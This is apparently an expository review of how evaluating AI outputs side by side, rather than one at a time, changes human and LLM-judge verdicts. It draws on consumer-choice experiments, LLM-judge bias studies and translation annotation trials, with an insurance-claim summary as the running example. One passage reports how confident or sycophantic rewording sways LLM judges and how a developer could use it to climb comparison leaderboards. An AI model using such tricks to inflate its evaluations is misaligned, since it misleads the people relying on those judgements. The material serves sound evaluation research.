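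Most of the disagreement between the two formats involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two picked opposite winners in 14%. Some of this is also ordinary disagreement between people. When the researchers compared one person's preferences with those of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the two formats agree 63% of the time. Pooled judgements should agree better than one person does with a group, so the format probably has some effect of its own, but a much smaller one than the overall disagreement rate suggests.

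It is unclear why the two methods give different results. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people who rated answers one at a time favoured dense answers, while people who compared them side by side favoured accuracy. But in the example they discuss at length, the comparers chose the dense answer and the raters marked it down.

The choice of format can still change which system looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time and the ratings-trained model's picks won 39%. When people rated the picks instead, the two sets scored almost the same.

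Newer studies also find that people disagree more about ties than about winners. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of AI answers, then excluded one who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs in each language. When neither the person nor an LLM judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

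High agreement on winners is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would agree about errors. Calling a tie requires a threshold, as flagging a summary does, and people set it in different places. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, some never called a tie and others did so for up to a quarter of pairs. Their rankings still agreed more when they compared than when they rated, with correlations between one person's ranking and the group's of 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Raters differed widely in how they used the scale. One gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Comparing avoids that problem, but an insurer that needs a yes or no for each summary still has to deal with it.

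The insurer could show two summaries together and still ask for a separate verdict on each. Bansal and colleagues asked people to rate both answers in a pair from 1 to 7 with both in view. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings put the answers in a different order than one-at-a-time ratings did. Seeing another answer may change how people score, even when nobody asks them to choose. But the researchers do not report how often a second round of one-at-a-time ratings would have disagreed with the first, and they had no answer key to show whether the side-by-side or one-at-a-time ratings were more accurate.

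## What comparison makes easier to judge and what it exaggerates

Showing a reviewer a second answer can change the first answer's score. The change helps only if the differences the reviewer notices are the ones that matter, which is the second premise of the argument for side-by-side review. Much of the evidence about people comes from 1990s experiments on imaginary purchases, and the evidence about LLM judges is less than two years old.

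### Why a second option changes the verdict

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary offered more. The evidence for the second difference was weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, but the reversal as a whole was very unlikely to be due to chance.

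Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. Hsee calls the number of entries hard to evaluate and the state of the cover easy to evaluate. Someone who sees only one option has to rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. Seeing a second dictionary with 20,000 entries makes the number of entries easier to judge, but it helps little with the cover, which people could already judge without a comparison.

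A buyer could reasonably prefer either dictionary, but *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) tested a pair in which one option was clearly better. Hsee asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken.

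| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Average offer from students who saw both | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only the larger set of dinnerware offered over $9 less for it than other students offered for the smaller set, because the larger one included nine broken pieces, which they could have thrown away. Students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one. Reviewers of AI summaries can make the same mistake. A reviewer who sees one summary at a time may mark down a full one for a clumsy sentence and approve a tidy one that leaves out half the claim, but would probably notice the missing half with both on the screen.

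Knowing the range of possible values can make an attribute easier to judge, even without a second option to compare. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an exam they had never heard of. Each student saw only one applicant, and the score varied between students. When students knew only that higher was better, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they also knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

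The same review describes an experiment in which this kind of background information made a reversal disappear. In the experiment, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
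|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |

One sentence of background had the same effect as showing a second CD player. An insurer might get some of the benefit of side-by-side review by telling its reviewers what a normal summary contains, such as how many exclusions a summary of a water-damage claim usually mentions. That would cost less than producing a second draft of every summary.

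### When comparison draws attention to the wrong thing

The students who saw both dictionaries may not have chosen well. The Marginal Revolution blog post *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that a dictionary with twice the entries is heavier and slower to search, so the torn cover may be a better basis for choosing than the number of entries. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) asks whether either way of evaluating options is reliable.

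Hsee and colleagues think that seeing options together is usually better, but they describe a case where it leads to a worse choice. A shopper compares two loudspeakers and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, with no other speaker to compare, the shopper can't hear the advantage but sees the ugly speaker every day. The person who settles the insurance claim will also read only one summary. A slightly smoother sentence that stands out only beside another draft makes no difference to that person, but a wrong policy limit does harm whether or not anyone compared the summaries.

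Comparison can also change how good both options look. The review cites work by Hsee and Leclerc in which low-quality products seemed more desirable side by side than alone, while high-quality products seemed less desirable. If this holds for AI outputs, two poor summaries could look acceptable when reviewed together.

Experience seems to reduce these effects without removing them. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes Sunstein on a study of baseball-card traders. Inexperienced traders who saw only one package offered more for ten valuable cards than for ten valuable cards plus three lesser ones. When they saw both packages, they offered more for the larger one. Experienced traders showed the same reversal, but less strongly.

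Later work suggests that people may discount attributes they know to be irrelevant when they compare options side by side. *Beyond preference reversal* (Li and Hsee, 2019) distinguishes an attribute's evaluability from its justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base the decision on it. Whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs is hard to evaluate but fair to consider, so it has more effect when people see candidates together. Whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination is easy to see but a bad reason to decide, and it has more effect when people see one candidate at a time. Four experiments supported this pattern. A confident tone is also easy to notice and a poor reason to trust a date of loss, so by this logic, side-by-side review should make claims reviewers less susceptible to tone, provided they consider it irrelevant.

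An insurer can learn only a limited amount about error checking from the shopping experiments, because Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, such as more entries or less distortion. A higher repair bill is neither better nor worse than a lower one, so a reviewer who sees £8,400 in one output and £4,800 in the other still has to open the claim file to find out which is right.

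### Differences that line up and differences that don't

People also find differences more readily between similar things than between dissimilar ones. In *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, Gentner and Markman (1994) gave 32 students a list of 40 word pairs and five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. Half the pairs were similar, like hotel and motel, and half were not, like magazine and kitten. The students listed differences for an average of 11.4 similar pairs and only 5.9 dissimilar ones, even though a magazine and a kitten presumably differ in more ways than a hotel and a motel.

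Gentner and Markman explain this with structural alignment. People compare two things by first matching up their parts and then noticing where the matched parts differ. Hotels and motels both have prices, so a hotel's higher price is an alignable difference. You can read a magazine, but a kitten has no matching feature, so that difference is nonalignable. Nearly all of the advantage for similar pairs came from alignable differences. On average, students listed these for 9.0 similar pairs and 3.9 dissimilar ones. The counts for nonalignable differences were 2.5 and 2.0, too close to tell apart.

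The students might have skipped the dissimilar pairs, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which each student saw only one kind. The gap shrank but remained, at 18.4 differences for similar pairs and 13.8 for dissimilar ones. Estes and Hasson challenged the wider theory, disputing that alignable differences are the more salient kind. Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005) address their challenge in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons*. The students also compared single words, so the results may not apply to a page of text.

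Suppose that a claim file records a burst pipe on 3 March and a repair bill of £4,800. It also contains a plumber's note that the pipe had been leaking for months, which matters because the policy excludes slow leaks. The language model writes two drafts:

- Draft A: "A pipe burst on 3 March and did £8,400 of damage to the kitchen."
- Draft B: "From the documents provided, it would seem that a pipe burst on 3 March and did £4,800 of damage to the kitchen."

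| | Draft A | Draft B | Claim file | What a comparison of the drafts reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair bill | £8,400 | £4,800 | £4,800 | At least one draft is wrong |
| Tone | Confident | Hesitant | – | A difference with no bearing on which figure is right |
| Slow leak | Missing | Missing | Recorded | Nothing |

The comparison helps most with the repair bill, because either figure would look plausible on its own. A reviewer who sees both drafts can spot the conflict in seconds and settle it by checking the file. But tone is just as easy to compare, and a hurried reviewer who doesn't open the file may choose draft A, which has the wrong figure, for its confident tone.

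The slow leak is the most serious problem, since it could mean that the insurer owes nothing. Both drafts omit it, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. If only draft B had omitted it, the reviewer might have noticed, but a detail missing from one draft may be easier to miss than conflicting figures. One remedy is to make every summary follow a template with a line for possible exclusions. The omission then appears as a blank or a "none" in a fixed place, which prompts a reviewer to check the file even when both drafts agree or there is only one draft.

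### How irrelevant features sway LLM judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparison makes LLM judges easier to distract. They used three features that should not count:

- assertiveness, meaning confident and authoritative phrasing
- prolixity, meaning denser and more elaborate language
- sycophancy, meaning a flattering or overly agreeable tone

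In the comparing condition, a judge saw two answers and replied A, B or tie. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and combined the results, because LLM judges often favour an answer for its position. In the scoring condition, the judge saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7.

The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to add one of the three features. They told this model to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. A preference counted as flipped if the judge then favoured the rewritten answer. Averaged over judges and features, preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared answers and 9% when they scored them. The three features flipped preferences about equally often.

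For another test, the researchers made 400 tasks, each with three formatting instructions that a simple program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. This let them make pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in one of the irrelevant features. The judges had to assess only how well each answer followed the instructions, so they should have called almost every pair a tie.

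| Judge (size in billions of parameters) | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

All four judges were small or mid-sized open models, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models, partly because those models had written and modified the answers. Size made little difference within the range tested, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipping slightly more often than the 3-billion one.

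Some of the flips on MT-Bench may not be mistakes. The questions are open-ended and have no answer key, and some rewritten answers may have been better. Some preferences might also have flipped after any rewording, and testing neutral rewrites would have measured how often that happens.

The formatting tasks give better evidence about errors, because the researchers knew which answers broke the instructions. They paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions and had the two larger models judge the pair. When the faulty answer also sounded assertive, the judges became much less accurate at comparing, but their accuracy at scoring hardly changed. The drop was sharpest when the answer broke only one or two instructions, and an insurer most needs its reviewers to catch such small faults in confident prose.

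Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit this. They rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive style, and those models climbed well up a leaderboard based on comparisons, while a leaderboard based on scores changed less. In a smaller test where the judge saw three answers, replacing one reversed the judge's order of the other two in 7 to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replacement.

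### Real differences that single scores hide

The scoring judges' steadiness may partly reflect a blunt scale, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 never flips and always reports a tie. Suppose a confident tone raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.3 points. If the judge rounds to whole numbers and its impressions are spread evenly between them, the two versions get different scores in only 30% of cases and tie in the rest. A perfectly consistent judge comparing the versions side by side would pick the confident one every time if nothing else separated them. Comparison would magnify a real 0.3-point improvement in the same way.

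*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that direct comparison can detect differences that coarse scores miss. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, the two answers got the same score even though the study's reference standard favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it picked a winner 98% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

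Other judges pick winners even when their average scores for the answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when asked to compare the answers, and often picked a different one when asked again.

Both formats are prone to bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave louder and quieter recordings the same average score when rating them one at a time, but favoured the louder recording 59% of the time in pairs, counting a tie as half. It scored angry recordings higher than neutral ones when rating them one at a time, but showed no clear preference in pairs.

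Newer text judges differ greatly in how much they favor answers with citations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with equivalent content, one of which displayed citations. GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. The judges could call a tie, so a judge that ignored citations might pick the cited answer less than 47% of the time. Extra length did not explain the effect, and merely naming a source was among the strongest triggers. In an insurer's summaries, a reference to a policy clause could have the same effect on a judge that never checks the clause.

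### Seeing two outputs or having to choose

Tripathi and colleagues changed two things at once by showing the comparing judge a second answer and asking for a different kind of response. Hsee and colleagues call the first evaluation mode (whether people see the options together or separately) and the second evaluation scale (whether they choose, rate or name a price). A choice requires at least two options, so an experiment that compares choices with scores given to single answers can't show which change caused the difference in results.

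In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) varied only whether LLM judges saw AI responses one at a time or two at a time. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, which native speakers graded from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and local accuracy. Eight LLM judges, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, graded the responses in the test set. In both conditions, they gave each response its own grade rather than choosing the better one.

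Every judge agreed better with the human grades when it was given two responses. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, rose by 6.3 to 12.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 32.2% to 38.5%. For each of the five grades, macro-F1 combines how many of the responses with that grade the judge finds and how often it is right when it gives that grade, then averages the results. The judges' grades also matched the human verdict on which response was better, or whether the two were equal, 10 to 18 percentage points more often. Adding a second, ungraded response helped more than adding three graded examples.

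As with the CD players, written guidance provided some of the benefit of comparison. Detailed descriptions of each grade raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points on average for judges that saw one response, but only by about 1 point for judges that saw two. A judge apparently needs something to measure a response against, which can be either a description or another response.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the human graders also saw both responses together. If seeing a pair shifts people's grades, a judge that sees the same pair could shift in the same direction and agree with them more without being more accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues also didn't add misleading features to the responses, so their results don't show whether a confident tone would raise the grades of a judge that sees each response separately.

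Both changes affect people's judgements. The students who priced CD players never had to choose one, so seeing the second player was enough to reverse their valuations. Hsee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everybody saw several products at once. People who had to choose one favoured cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic.

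The more recent *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found a similar pattern for AI text. Participants agreed about equally with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences, but when asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% picked the AI, 23.4% the human, and 32.7% had no preference. The study attributes the preference for the AI to its style and structure. The need to choose may not be the only cause of the difference between the two results, because participants were also judging a whole set of comments by then.

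*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) studies judges that favour text in their own style. It argues that one familiar stylistic cue can raise a response's scores for accuracy, depth and clarity all at once, and proposes more comparisons, with the judge picking a winner on each quality separately. Narrower questions make it harder for a general impression to decide every result, but the judges in the formatting tasks also had a narrow question, and a confident tone still misled them.

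The more cautious design is to show both outputs and ask for a separate verdict on each. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used this design with human raters, who were told to score each response independently and to use the other only to keep their scoring consistent. It is unclear whether people can do this, since the students who compared two CD players also priced each one separately, and the comparison still changed their prices.

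An insurer could test this with its own reviewers by planting the same wrong figures in confident and hesitant summaries. Some reviewers would see one summary at a time, others would see two and judge each, and others would see two and choose one. If reviewers who judge each of two summaries miss more errors in confident prose than those who see one at a time, then seeing a second summary does harm even when reviewers don't have to choose. If only the reviewers who choose do worse, the insurer can keep showing two summaries and ask reviewers to judge each one instead.

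## Marking errors with several outputs on one screen

The third premise of the argument for side-by-side review is that people mark more of the real errors when they see several outputs together. The most direct experiments come from machine translation, where researchers have long paid professionals to highlight a system's mistakes. Translators who check a text are in much the same position as the claims reviewer, because both have a source to check against.

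### One translation in view or two

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators checked AI translations of news stories, covering 377 short passages from Chinese to English and 104 longer ones from English to German. To mark an error, they highlighted it, gave it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and called it major if it significantly changed the meaning. In one condition, they marked the errors in a single translation. In another, they saw two systems' translations of the same passage and marked the errors in both. In a third, they saw two translations and only said which was better. This cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. The same three people judged each passage in all three conditions.

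| | One in view, errors marked | Two in view, errors marked | Two in view, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Consistency, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |

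The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. They used each person's marks to determine which translation was better, or whether the two tied, and compared the results across people. When two translations share wording, consistency is how often a translator who marks an error in that wording in one translation also marks it in the other.

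With two translations in view, the translators agreed slightly more about the Chinese–English pairs and noticeably more about the English–German ones, although even 0.36 is weak agreement. In the Chinese–English set, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for the shortest third of passages (about 13 English words on average) but fell from 0.20 to 0.17 for the longest third (about 53 words). The difficulty of comparing two long texts may not explain that fall, since agreement in the English–German set rose even for passages of about 129 words.

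Consistency changed far more than agreement did. It is also the result that is easiest to misread.

### Consistent marks and correct marks

A reviewer can become more consistent without finding more errors. For example, the insurer's language model might write £8,400 instead of £4,800 in two drafts of the same summary, and the reviewer might catch 44% of such errors. If the reviewer reads the drafts on different days and the two attempts are independent, the reviewer has a 19% chance of marking the error in both drafts, a 49% chance of marking it in only one and a 31% chance of marking it in neither. Of the errors the reviewer marks at least once, only 28% are marked in both drafts.

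With both drafts on the screen, the reviewer may judge the repair bill once and apply that judgment to both. If so, the reviewer has a 44% chance of marking the error in both drafts and a 56% chance of marking it in neither. Consistency rises from 28% to 100%, but the hit rate stays at 44%. The insurer's chance of catching the wrong bill at least once falls to 44%, from 69% with two separate readings. False alarms are repeated too, because a reviewer who wrongly distrusts a correct date will now mark it in both drafts.

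Consistent marking is still valuable for ranking translation systems, which was the researchers' main purpose. If two systems make the same mistake and a translator marks it in only one of them, that system looks worse for no good reason. Consistent marking probably explains why the two translations tied more often when translators saw both. An insurer choosing between two language models would benefit in the same way, but one that wants correct summaries needs a higher hit rate.

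Part of the gain in consistency may come from practice and familiarity rather than the display. The translators marked the single translations in 2023, for a different project, and the pairs in 2024. By then they had another year's experience, had done other annotation work, and had seen every translation at least once before.

Song and colleagues also measured consistency between systems that the translators never saw side by side. It rose too, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. The researchers suggest that comparing translations sharpened people's standards in general, but a year of practice could have done the same. If the cause of that rise affected all pairs equally, it accounts for about half of the gain for the pairs on the same screen. The remaining gain, 21 points for Chinese–English and 16 for English–German, can more safely be attributed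 to seeing both translations at once.

### Did the translators find more real errors?

The best evidence that the translators caught more errors side by side comes from accuracy errors. In the Chinese–English passages, they marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations together. Part of the increase came from relabelling, since some errors that they had put under terminology or style in 2023 became accuracy errors in 2024. But the researchers also checked 50 randomly chosen passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked side by side but missed when they saw one translation at a time. The researchers suspect that an error stands out most when only one of the two translations contains it.

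This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers picked the system with the largest increase in accuracy errors, where missed errors were most likely to turn up. They don't say how many missed errors they found, or how many errors the translators had marked in 2023 and then overlooked in 2024. A second look at the same text can also reveal new errors, whatever else is on the screen. In the English–German passages, the mix of error types hardly changed.

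Showing translators two translations at once did not raise the total number of marks much. The average for each English–German translator rose from 900 with one translation in view to 946 with two, though this may only be because one system appeared in two of the pairs. Among the eight Chinese–English translators, the average fell from 2,936 to 2,642.

The fall was larger among seven of the eight translators. The researchers left the eighth out of their main results because this person marked so many more errors than the others. Calculating from the published average and spread gives this translator a side-by-side total of about 6,900 and the other seven an average of about 2,030. The researchers don't give the same person's total for single translations, but even the highest value their figures allow would leave the other seven with an average of about 2,550. Those seven therefore marked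 at least a fifth fewer errors with two translations in view.

The translators may have dropped trivial complaints and paid more attention to meaning, as an insurer would want, or they may only have become less strict about style. Either change would produce similar totals. The researchers could not tell which had happened because they had no list of the errors actually present.

### From one translation to four

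In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test. In error span annotation (ESA), a translator highlights minor and major errors, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The contrastive version shows several translations of the same document side by side, and the translator marks and scores each one. The researchers used ten English-to-Japanese translations of 38 documents, nine by AI systems and one by a human. The documents included news, social media posts and narrated videos.

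Professional translators worked with one, two, three or four translations in view, in random order. Any translator who saw a document saw all its translations in the same format. This avoids the year's gap and the repeated reading that complicate the earlier study. The researchers also slipped in two duplicates to check whether people gave the same translation the same score twice.

| Translations in view | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
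|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Average gap between two people's scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap between one person's two scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Average score of the ten translations | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

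The researchers recommend showing three translations at once, because people were fastest and disagreed least with each other when they had three in view. They took 31% less time per segment (roughly a paragraph of one translation) than with one translation in view, partly because they had to read the source only once for all three. The improvement in agreement between people is also larger than chance would easily explain. People's agreement with themselves, however, was worst with two translations in view and best with four.

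The translators marked fewer errors per segment whenever they saw more than one translation. The count fell by about a third with two in view, a fifth with three and a sixth with four. This accounts for much of the time they saved. Per marked error, they were only 13% faster with three translations than with one, and slightly slower with two. The drop in marked errors contrasts with the paper's opening illustration, in which a translator misses errors in a single translation but finds them when several are in view.

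Fewer marks could mean that translators flag less correct text or that they miss more real errors. For example, if 100 segments contain 200 real errors, translators who see one translation at a time might make 190 marks, 130 on real errors and 60 on correct text. With three translations in view, they might make 150 marks. If 125 of those are on real errors, they have made 35 fewer false alarms and missed only five more errors, so they have become much better at telling errors from correct text. If only 100 are on real errors, they have missed 30 more errors and made only ten fewer false alarms. The table would look the same in both cases, because nobody knew how many errors the Japanese translations really contained.

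A translator who suspects an odd phrase may accept it after seeing that another system chose it too. This prevents a false alarm if the phrase is correct, but the translator misses a real error if both systems made the same mistake. A translator with three outputs to check may also read each one less carefully.

The scores are consistent with reviewers becoming more lenient overall, although fewer false alarms would also raise them. All ten translations scored higher in every condition with several in view. The weakest system gained the most, rising from 58.0 when its translation was shown alone to between 64.5 and 68.7 when it was shown with others. The system that scored highest alone rose from 80.4 to between 82.5 and 85.4. In the shopping research, poor products also seemed more desirable side by side. An insurer that sends back any summary scoring below 65 would have rejected the weakest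 system's average work when reviewers saw it alone or with two others, but accepted it when they saw it with one other or three.

Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether the other translations on the screen distort a translation's score. Its position made very little difference. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered its score by about half a point on average, and more similar translations lowered it by about 0.2 points. The researchers reasonably call these effects negligible, but they measured them by comparing screens that all showed several translations. Going from one translation to several changed the average score by four to seven points.

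Translations on the same screen also received closer scores, typically 13 to 15 points apart, versus 18 to 20 for translations on different screens. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that people score more consistently when they can compare. Anchoring would produce much the same pattern, since someone who has just given one translation 80 may hesitate to give the next one 50.

A smaller trial in the same paper changed the instructions but still showed translators one translation at a time. They got clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale that described each level. They marked 3.5 errors per segment, up from 2.8 with the old instructions, and took 11% longer. The gap between two people's scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4. Here too, nobody knows how many of the extra marks were right, but an insurer that wants its reviewers to mark more could try better instructions before buying a second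 draft.

The smaller trial used a different group of translators. With the same instructions and one translation in view, they spent 167 seconds per segment, compared with 78 for the main group. They also marked nearly twice as many errors. Some of the difference is because the two groups checked different sets of systems, but who does the checking may matter more than how many outputs are on the screen.

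### A large evaluation adopts the method

WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, made contrastive evaluation one of the main changes to its contest between translation systems. Under its published rules, annotators see three outputs at once with the rest of the document in view. Because every annotator works this way, the contest has no one-at-a-time group that could show whether seeing three outputs helps people find errors. Zouhar and colleagues had tested the method on English–Japanese translation, but the organisers removed that direction from the related contest for automated checkers because they might not be able to get human evaluations for it.

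In that second contest, WMT asks the automated checkers to find errors in 21 language pairs and ranks them by how well they reproduce the errors that people marked. A checker loses credit for finding a real mistake that the annotators overlooked. In another task, the checkers pick out the segments without errors. WMT counts a segment as error-free if people marked nothing in it and gave it a score of at least 85. If annotators who see three outputs mark fewer errors and give higher scores, as they did in the Japanese test, more segments will qualify. The Japanese test left open whether those additional segments are really free of errors.

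An insurer that trains an LLM judge on its reviewers' marks would face the same problem. The judge would learn to miss the same errors they miss, and its high agreement with the reviewers would look like accuracy.

### Readers who see two or three answers

Translators are experts with a source text in front of them. Many people who read AI answers have no source and little knowledge of the subject, so a second answer may be their only hint that the first is wrong.

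An early experiment tested such readers with text from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had edited the supporting details to match each answer. Participants could not look anything up, and afterwards they answered three questions about the content.

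People who read two conflicting passages did better on the questions than people whose two passages agreed, once the researchers adjusted for how many of the passages were correct and for several other factors. Without that adjustment, the two groups' average scores were about the same. Several participants said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully. With three passages, conflict had no detectable benefit. Some people sided with the majority, and the researchers suspect that three passages were also too much to read closely.

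When the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 participants who had first given a different answer switched to the one in the passages. Sixteen of the 57 had correctly said the United Kingdom before they read two or three passages that all said Germany, and 15 of them changed their answer to Germany. When two passages agreed and a third differed, 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer. It matters little here that GPT-3.5 is long out of date, because the researchers chose and edited the passages themselves. The larger weakness is that all these results come from one question about Nobel prizes.

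In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used many more questions and let people search the internet. For each question, they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for its two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each. Participants saw both answers next to the question and then gave their own. The researchers tested this on 122 questions about which the model was least confident. Some were about long stories, some were logic puzzles, and others asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

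People who saw the two answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. The researchers then split the questions by whether the model's most common answer in 20 attempts was right.

| The model's usual answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

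The improvement in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Those are the cases a reviewer needs to catch, so the display helped most where people had least to correct. When the model's usual answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, because the less likely suggestion was sometimes correct, compared with 29% of the cases where they rejected the suggestions.

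Xu and colleagues found that participants shown two different answers to the same question tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The disagreement should have warned them, since normally at most one answer can be right. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by telling someone what to look for in a long story. They did harm when checking was tedious and a wrong suggestion let people skip it. On 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, most people working alone answered correctly, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions did not.

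A claim file is also a long document, so two drafts with different repair bills might show a reviewer which page to open, as the suggestions did for the long stories. But the experiment compared two answers with none, so we can't tell whether a single answer would have helped just as much.

### Displays that line the outputs up

Reviewers have to find the differences between outputs before they can judge them, and this gets harder as the number of outputs grows. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that arranges dozens of responses in a grid. It can colour identical stretches of text, or the five words that most distinguish each response from the rest.

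Its most elaborate feature finds sentences that play the same part in different responses. The program measures how many words each pair of sentences shares, relative to their length. Starting with the most similar pair, it puts two sentences in the same group if they are similar enough and occur at roughly the same point in their responses. It merges groups only if at least 70% of the sentences in the result come from different responses. The interface either gives each group its own colour in the grid or lists the group's sentences one below the other, with repeated words in grey.

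Greying out the words that match the previous draft does mechanically what people do when they match up the parts of two similar things. If one draft says "A pipe burst on 3 March and did £8,400 of damage" and the next is identical except that it says £4,800, every word of the second sentence turns grey except the figure. But the greying is easy to defeat because the program compares words by position. If the second draft begins "It would seem that a pipe burst", all the later words move along by four places and nothing turns grey, so the wrong figure no longer stands out.

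Gero and colleagues tested the interface against a plain list of responses with 24 graduate students, who used both. In the first task, the students chose and edited one of nine AI rewrites of an email. The interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Nine short emails are few enough to read in full, and some students found the grid overwhelming.

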